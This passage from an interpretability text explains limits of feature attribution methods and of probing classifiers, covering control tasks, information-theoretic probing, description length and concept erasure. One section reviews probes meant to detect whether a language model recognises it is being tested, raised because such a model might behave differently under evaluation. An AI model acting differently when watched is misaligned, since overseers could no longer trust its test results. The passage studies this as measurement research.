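The example belongs to the family of models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this family to show that such errors are not rare. It proves that, for suitable reference distributions, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope for more than a quarter of the models. (The proof needs reference values that average zero, a condition missing from the stated result.) For $n = 2$ and the reference values above, the sign is wrong whenever $a$ lies between 1/2 and 4, which happens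 about 31% of the time.

### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For such a model the two properties fix the answer:

$$a_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

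where $X_j$ follows the reference distribution. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP in the version that fills in features independently. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds to one feature within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, and has two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". She decides between them by applying some rule to the attribution. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in the class that rise, that it answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fall, that it answers "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every such rule

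$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

For a rich enough class of models, no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between specificity and sensitivity than guessing. The highest sum of the two that such a rule can guarantee is 1, and rules that ignore the model already reach it. A coin flip has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, and always answering "falling" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

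The theorem's guarantee applies to the worst models in the class, so it does not imply that attributions perform at chance on the average network. It also does not rule out any combination of axioms, though some later authors say it does. An appendix to the original paper proves that SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, and that Integrated Gradients does too under mild smoothness conditions. Yet Car​aker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata.

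### How the proof works

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. When the training data serve as the reference, one training case outside the neighbourhood is enough. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains functions that behave as hypothesised inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they cannot represent these functions.

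The proof keeps the model fixed near $x$ and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. For example, let $x = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, with reference values of −2 and 2 equally likely. Between −1 and 1, one model has slope 1 and another has slope −1. Both are flat left of −1 and have slope $\beta$ right of 1.

| Behaviour near $x$ | Output at −2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution |
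|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | 0 | $1 + \beta$ | $-\beta/2$ |
| Falling | 1 | 0 | $-1 + \beta$ | $-\beta/2$ |

With $\beta = -10$, both models get an attribution of 5. With $\beta = 0$, both get 0, even though both respond to the feature. A rule that uses only the attribution must therefore return "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which gives the inequality.

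The theorem restricts the user to the attribution of a single input. If she had attributions for two neighbouring inputs with the same reference, then by completeness their totals would differ by exactly the change in the output. But she could find that change by running the model on both inputs.

### Why the gradient escapes for very small changes

The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour right next to $x$, so changing the model elsewhere does not affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can perfectly separate sensitive models from nearly insensitive ones if the change in the feature is small enough. Making the change smaller does not help Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because their reference inputs stay fixed.

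How small the change must be depends on the model, and in the proof the distance is chosen after the model is fixed. A network can be flat near $x$ and steep just beyond, so no single distance works for every network in a rich class. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the zero gradient at $x = 2$ correctly predicts the effect of lowering $x$ to 1.5 but not to 0.5.

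### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, using five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each and drew 20 test cases. For each feature they examined, they changed its value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

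In the recourse task, a rule predicted from the attribution whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, a rule predicted from the attribution's size whether the output was more sensitive to the feature than in 80% of comparison cases. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each rule to trace the whole trade-off between the rule's sensitivity and specificity.

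SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The image result has limited bearing on how people use saliency maps, because it concerns changes to single pixels and people read the maps by region.

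The recourse rule also puts SHAP and Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage unrelated to the theorem. For a linear model $f(x) = wx$, their score is $w(x - x')$, which has the opposite sign to the slope whenever $x$ is below the reference value $x'$. If the reference is the average, this happens in roughly half of cases, so a rule based on the score's sign would do about as well as guessing. Dividing the score by $x - x'$ would recover the slope exactly. The sign reversal may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an average reference than with each feature's minimum, since no value in the data lies below the minimum. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring the slope's sign directly from the score's sign, as some published applications do, and weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about the slope.

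### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know how the output responds to a change can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this remedy. The user tries $n$ random values of the feature within a range of width $\delta$, and calls the model sensitive if the output ever moves. An insensitive model never fails this test. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a response of size $\varepsilon$ is

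$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five queries detect the response 92% of the time. The formula assumes the response does not peak at the edge of the range, where each query's chance of finding it can be half as large.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give more than 90% sensitivity. That is fewer than the number they used for SHAP on tabular data, where 500 samples of feature subsets and 100 reference cases required about 50,000 evaluations per explanation.

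A lender who wants to know whether an extra £2,000 of income would reverse a refusal has no reason to infer it from an attribution, because running the model once with the higher income gives the answer. With direct queries like this, the user learns only about the changes they try, and an altered case may be out of distribution, as in removal tests.

### Replies to the theorem

The worst case may not be typical. Training does not pick networks from the class at random, and a network fitted to real data may seldom bend between the case and the reference in the way the proof requires. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure acquired in training could make attributions more informative in practice, but they found little evidence of this in their experiments. Anyone who relies on it needs evidence, which developers can look for in their own model by comparing its attributions with direct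 queries on a sample of cases.

A defender of SHAP can also reply that it answers a different question, such as why an applicant scored below the average applicant. The score of −0.75 in the first example correctly answers a question of that kind. This is a good defence of the values, but it does not justify how people use them. The theorem concerns the step from "this feature accounts for the difference from the reference" to "changing this feature would have this effect".

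Other critics object that Shapley values can misstate which features are relevant to a prediction. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone except people who have both a low income and existing debt. An applicant with a high income and existing debt gets her loan. Her income guarantees this, so clearing the debt would change nothing. If incomes and debts are independent and each is equally likely to be high or low, present or absent, the approval rates are:

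| Known about the applicant | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| High income | 1 |
| Existing debt | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of income is $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{3}{8}$, and that of debt is $\frac{1}{2}\left(-\frac{1}{4} + 0\right) = -\frac{1}{8}$. Debt gets a negative score, although it made no difference to this applicant, because the Shapley average includes the case where her income is unknown, and in that case debt lowers an applicant's chances. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, which shows that SHAP can also rank features in the wrong order when every feature can only be true or false.

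A feature can affect a model's output even when its attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. But a criterion's effects can also average out to zero if it raises the ratio when another criterion is in force and lowers it otherwise.

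### Disagreement between methods

Users often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies about this for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about which features were most important, or about the features' order or signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

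The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)\,|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the fraction of top features that two methods share. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. If one method's top three features are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (+) and history (+), feature and sign agreement are 2/3, while rank and signed rank agreement are zero. The remaining measures compare how the two methods order a chosen set of features, using either Spearman's rank correlation or the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

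Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on criminal-justice records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For the news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when scoring pixels.

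Some of these measures need to be compared with the values that random rankings would give. The criminal-justice data have only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, so a high value on these data means little. The news articles averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 on the top 11. The feature agreement of 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input is well above that.

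In a second study, 25 participants from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations for the criminal-justice network. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, but the researchers had chosen the pairs to cover a range of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how common disagreement is. When participants saw disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

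In the paper's headline result, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. The figure is based on the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal heuristics, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers show little sign of an accepted procedure.

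People who choose the more intuitive explanation are selecting for plausibility and can miss a fault in the model, such as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased.

### Whether disagreement shows an error

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, unless they are meant to compute the same quantity. Most of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured are between methods that compute different quantities. In their tabular experiments, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. We would expect this if all four methods worked correctly, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two also multiply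 by the feature's value or its distance from the reference. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, the correct gradient is +1 and the correct SHAP value is −0.75.

Krishna and colleagues also found that attribution methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, and suggest that the methods may produce different false explanations as models become more complex. Disagreement could also grow if the explanations were all true, because the methods measure different things. Some measure the function's slope at one point, while others compare its output there with its output at a distant reference, and these two quantities are less closely related when the function curves between the points.

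Users can test the conclusions they draw from attribution scores by running the model. If one user infers from the gradient that more income would help an applicant, and another infers from SHAP that it would not, running the model with a higher income will show who is right. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, but this is true only of the scores themselves.

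Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. For the models that Rawal and colleagues rebuilt, LIME and SHAP both wrongly picked out the same harmless feature. Developers can also train for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This may give users a model that is easier to explain consistently, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

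### Equally good models that rank features differently

Retraining the model can also change the rankings, even if the attribution method stays the same. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. A model that returns $x_1$ and a model that returns $x_2$ make identical predictions, but a faithful attribution ranks $x_1$ highest for the first model and $x_2$ highest for the second.

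Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, start from this situation in their May 2026 preprint. They call a ranking faithful if it orders features as the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it decides every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in which scores add up. Their premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, one model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.

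A ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model. But some model has the opposite order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion nearly restates its premise. A faithful attribution can change when the model changes. If a lender's old model relied on income and its new one relies on debt, their explanations should differ. The result matters more for claims about the data or the world, such as "income is the main driver of default", which people often base on the attributions of a single trained model.

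How widely the result applies depends on its premise. Caraker and colleagues derive the premise convincingly for features with symmetric roles. If exchanging two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, exchanging them inside a model gives an equally accurate model with the reverse ranking. They also claim that any correlation makes the premise inevitable, but they admit that one step of that argument is informal, and their simulations show that correlation alone is not enough. At a correlation of 0.7, the order flipped between retrained models about half the time when both features had equal effects on the outcome, 19% of the time when the effects differed by 0.1, and never when they differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the preprint gives a flip rate of 48% in one table and zero in another.

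The preprint also reports 305 theorems checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The proof of the main theorem uses no special axioms, but it takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis. Lean therefore confirms that the conclusion follows if models rank features in opposite orders, but it does not check whether the models in a given application do.

The quantitative results depend on further assumptions that Lean does not test. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the researchers take two axioms: a formula for how often the trees split on each correlated feature, and that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. Lean verifies that, under these axioms, the dominant feature's importance is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times another's, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the researchers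 measured split ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. They describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Formal checking did expose two inconsistencies in their original axioms.

The remedy proposed by Caraker and colleagues, DASH, averages the size of the SHAP values over many retrained models and reports a tie when the order of two features is unstable. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. They acknowledge that the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. They also recommend DASH for explaining a lender's refusal to an applicant, but it suits that purpose less well because only one of those models was used to decide her application.

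## What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose a probe predicts words' parts of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The activations must then contain enough information to work out the part of speech of most words. This information may be easy to read because the network has already combined each word with its context. Or the probe may have learned from its labels which words are nouns, and may use the activations only to identify the word. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these cases or show whether the network uses the property that the probe predicts.

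### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn from labels alone. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, using English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, matching the frequencies of the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Light" might then be a preposition in every sentence. They trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on these random ones, which they called a control task. The difference in accuracy is the selectivity:

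$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The random tags do not depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. Words recur, so it can use these tags in new sentences, but it can only guess the tag of a word that was not in the training data. If 95% of the words in the test sentences occurred in training and guesses are right 12% of the time, the highest expected control accuracy is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.12 = 95.6\%$.

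| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, a popular way of keeping probes simple, did not make this probe more selective. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 93.0% on the control task. But a simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, so restricting a probe can also make it miss information.

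High accuracy on the control task shows that a probe can memorise, but it may not have done so on the real task. In the example with a control ceiling of 95.6%, a probe that reached this ceiling and had perfect accuracy on the real task would have a selectivity of only 4.4 points, even if the activations encoded part of speech in the simplest possible way.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. The control task assigns each word a fixed random tag, so it is easier on a layer where words are easy to identify. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on recognising individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, although the paper's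 other experiments had suggested that the probe was selective. The paper therefore questions the premise that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activations $R$:

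$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activations. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ is never smaller, so

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so by this definition researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and choosing a weaker one for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse.

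The mutual information $I(T; R)$ between words' parts of speech $T and the network's activations $R$ is almost independent of the network. The activations are computed from the sentence $S$, so they can't add information to it, and $I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, and the two quantities are equal. This assumption is mild because two long vectors of real numbers are very unlikely to match exactly, and it should hold even for a network with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about the language.

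Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText.

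The Turkish result would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's activations determine the word and so contain everything that fastText's vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. Their experiment therefore measured what these probes could learn from the available data, which is closer to ease of extraction than to mutual information. The objection holds for perfect probes, which nobody has. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

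### Limiting what the reader can compute

An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but only a reader with enormous computing power could use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that replaces the ideal reader with the best predictor from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$:

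$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor does not see $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase it.

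For example, let $X$ be two random bits and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ. A linear classifier that reads the two bits can do no better than guessing, so the input has no usable information for it. If a layer of the network contains a unit that is 1 when the bits differ, the same kind of classifier can read $Y$ perfectly from that layer, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information with $Y$ is 1 bit for both the input and the layer. A classifier with a hidden layer could also get the full bit from the raw input, so its usable information would be the same for both. Researchers therefore have to name the family of probes when they report such a result. Linear probes are a reasonable choice for studying what the next layer could easily use, since each layer begins with a linear step.

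*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to ask what activations contribute beyond a baseline $B$, such as a word's context-free vector:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score can miss information that only the activations provide. If each provides 2 bits about the property and they share 1 bit, the difference is zero. But a probe that reads both gets 3 bits, so the activations add 1 bit to the baseline's 2.

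### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations $h$, while only the sender has the labels $y$. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length of this online code is

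$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, block $i$ ends at label $t_i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.

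For example, 1,000 labels with four possible values can be split into blocks that end at 100, 400 and 1,000. Encoding the first block takes 2 bits per label, or 200 bits, for any task. If real labels then need 0.5 bits each in the second block and 0.25 in the third, the total is $200 + 150 + 150 = 500$ bits. If random labels need 2 bits each and then 1, the total is $200 + 600 + 600 = 1{,}400$ bits. The probes for real and random labels could still reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels.

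Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / random tags | Code length (thousand bits), real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. A different code, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters, gave similar results. Training with it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags at layer 0, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

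Selectivity and description length can rank layers differently. In this table, layer 2 has the higher selectivity (7.9 against 5.6), but layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags. Random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, which raises its selectivity without making the real tags easier to learn. The code length for the real tags therefore measures more directly how easily a probe can extract part of speech from a layer, though it still depends on the probe's design and the number of labels.

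Another approach is to withhold the correct labels. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, continue training a language model on mathematics problems with random rewards and measure how much its accuracy improves. They compared two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, using identical responses and rewards for both. With responses written by the earlier version, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. The models cannot have learned the answers from random rewards. But this training changes the network, so the result shows what the model can do after more training and is only indirect evidence of what its activations contained beforehand.

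### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

As Alain and Bengio's linear probe on raw pixels showed, information can be present even when a probe fails to find it.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, report results that illustrate this, although they interpret the results differently. They tested whether LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, could identify whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Linear probes on the output of the model's visual encoder, the part that processes the image, were right about 50% of the time. The smaller version of the model gave correct written answers 63% of the time, and the larger version 74%. A language model without access to the images scored 25.6%, so the wording of the questions did not reveal the answers.

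All of LLaVA's information about an image came through the visual encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained more spatial information than the probes recovered. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the encoder's features over the whole image before fitting the probes, which probably removed much of the information about where things were. A weak probe on averaged features cannot establish their conclusion that the encoder loses the spatial information.

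### Matching the control to the task

Chandhok and colleagues also ran a control task with randomly shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs. This description leaves out an essential part of Hewitt and Liang's design, which assigned the random labels to words that appeared again in the test sentences. If every image has its own random label, even a probe that memorised every training label would score at chance on new images, so a low score there is no evidence of limited capacity. The control task can still reveal mistakes such as the same image appearing in both the training and test data.

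*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to its task more carefully. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the activation's position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. A probe that uses only position should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

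### Surface-feature controls

A probe can be highly selective and still detect only a superficial difference between texts. If every positive example is a question and every negative one is an instruction, a probe that detects questions will be accurate on the real labels. It will fail on random labels, which don't depend on whether the text is a question, so its selectivity will be high. Ruling this out requires another control, such as a classifier trained on the text but not the activations.

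This problem is acute in detecting benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. One method trains a probe to distinguish texts the model has seen from texts it has not. Researchers often use texts published after the model's training as the unseen set, so the two sets also differ in topic and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites a finding that classifiers with no access to the model do well on such data. An earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on one collection split by date. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset.

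Braun requires two sets that, without contamination, nobody could tell apart from the text alone. His method also corrects the probe's accuracy at each layer for the estimated effect of surface differences. This correction was noisy. When it was recomputed on different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the significance test. Accounting for this noise changed the only significant result from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$. The method found no contamination even in deliberately contaminated models, and Braun leaves open whether models have a direction that marks familiar text.

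### Probe directions that change with the prompt

Safety researchers want to know whether a model can detect when it is being tested, because it might then behave differently. A common probe for this averages the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space, and its score is the largest $|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over the model's layers on a separate set of texts. The method does not specify how to word the prompts.

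In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending only on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had found opposite trends, both within this range. Extreme correlations are common with only four models, but each pair's trend was largely reproducible across different halves of the test items. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

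The directions also differed between prompt pairs. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.3749. A researcher who checked only whether a direction was stable on new texts would have missed this difference.

Noël also built control directions for one of the published studies by randomly swapping which prompt in each matched pair counted as positive. These directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. The score uses the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. The test items make this worse, because one class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier given only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. It was trained on these labels and the probe directions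 were not, so the results are not directly comparable, but the classifier's result shows how much a direction could gain by responding to format.

More test items would barely improve comparisons between models, because different prompts rank the models differently. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, Noël estimates that ranking them reliably requires averaging over about nine pairs of prompts. He measured smaller differences among the four Qwen2.5 models, and for differences that small, no number of prompts would be enough without more test items as well.

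## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers, and a comparison set on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. They then probed the networks for tense. For one network design, a probe recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%.

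Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly the same. In an artificial task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the experimenters inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still tell which strings contained one far more often than chance. Smaller networks kept less of the irrelevant information.

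Testing whether a network uses a property requires intervening on its activations. Researchers erase the property from an activation, move the activation along a probe's direction, or swap in part of an activation from another input. They then run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase a property by linear projection. They train a linear probe for it and subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1:

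$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing the first probe's direction stops that probe from detecting the property, but a new probe may find it along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains another probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The control removes the same number of random directions.

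The table gives results for BERT's final activations. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, because in this setting the word was in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
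| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The part-of-speech result is fairly convincing, since random removal did little harm. Elazar and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that grammatical relations also matter. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them leaves the network able to do very little. When the word was hidden from BERT, as it is during training, targeted and random removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%.

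Phrase boundaries illustrate the difference between encoding information and using it. A probe identifies the start of a phrase much more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, yet removing this information slightly improved the model's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it, so the result applies only to the final step.

### Erasing correlated properties by mistake

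In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object that erasure also removes whatever correlates with the property. They prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions. The first is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of the first dimension alone does not use gender, even though a probe could read gender from the second.

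| Person | Share of data | Activation | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, woman | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Surgeon, man | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Surgeon, woman | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Nurse, man | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |

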